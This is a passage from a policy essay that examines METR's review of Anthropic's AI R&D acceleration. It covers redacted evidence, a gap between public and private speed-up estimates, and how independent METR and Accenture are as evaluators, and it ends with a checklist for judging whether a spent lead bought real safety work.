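Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR gave the company a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

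The reason is fair, since publishing the methods could also shorten the national lead. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over other companies, and the reason does not explain why the government should not see the evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi urges Congress to subpoena the full report. Officials could read it in confidence, as they do reports on banks.

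METR also compared two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. In the private one, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, doubling the pace of progress is one mark of a "highly capable" model, so the company has a reason to prefer a figure just below two.

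### Whether the evaluators are too close

The American Conservative suggests that the evaluators Amodei favours are too close to him. It reports that METR gets some of its money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, in response to questions about its funding, says it relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. This addresses the charge that the companies pay METR, but not the one about a donor's family ties.

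METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR said publicly that the company had understated its own acceleration. McCandlish said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions, and this one was inconvenient for Anthropic.

METR depends on the companies more for access than for money. It cannot do this kind of research without their data, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to renew the arrangement. Examiners can become deferential even without this dependence. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found that its supervisors had been too reluctant to challenge banks, although the law guaranteed them access. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would remove a company's power to shut them out, but regulators would still have to rotate staff to keep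 them from becoming deferential.

The case against Accenture is stronger than the case against METR, though The American Conservative wrongly says Anthropic is paying the firm $1 billion over five years. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least that much in AI safety over the period. Anthropic will still pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should examine a developer with which they do other significant business, a standard Accenture does not meet.

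### A checklist for a lead that has been spent

1. How much time did each company hold back, and from what? Holding back only a release leaves the company's research free to continue.

2. What safety work did the company finish in that time, and has anyone outside checked it? Anthropic's 18,000 repaired security issues could be trivial or serious. OpenAI said it had patched the production weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the summer, but neither had verified the repairs.

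3. What did rivals do meanwhile? If they released faster or hired its researchers, the leader may have spent its company lead without slowing the frontier much.

4. How long is the national lead afterwards, on the same index as before? A four-month slowdown by every American developer should shorten it by about four months. If it is unchanged, either Chinese developers slowed down as well or the American ones kept going. A lead that shrinks only on public scores, while evaluators see unreleased models improving as fast as ever, means that the companies have delayed their sales and nothing else.
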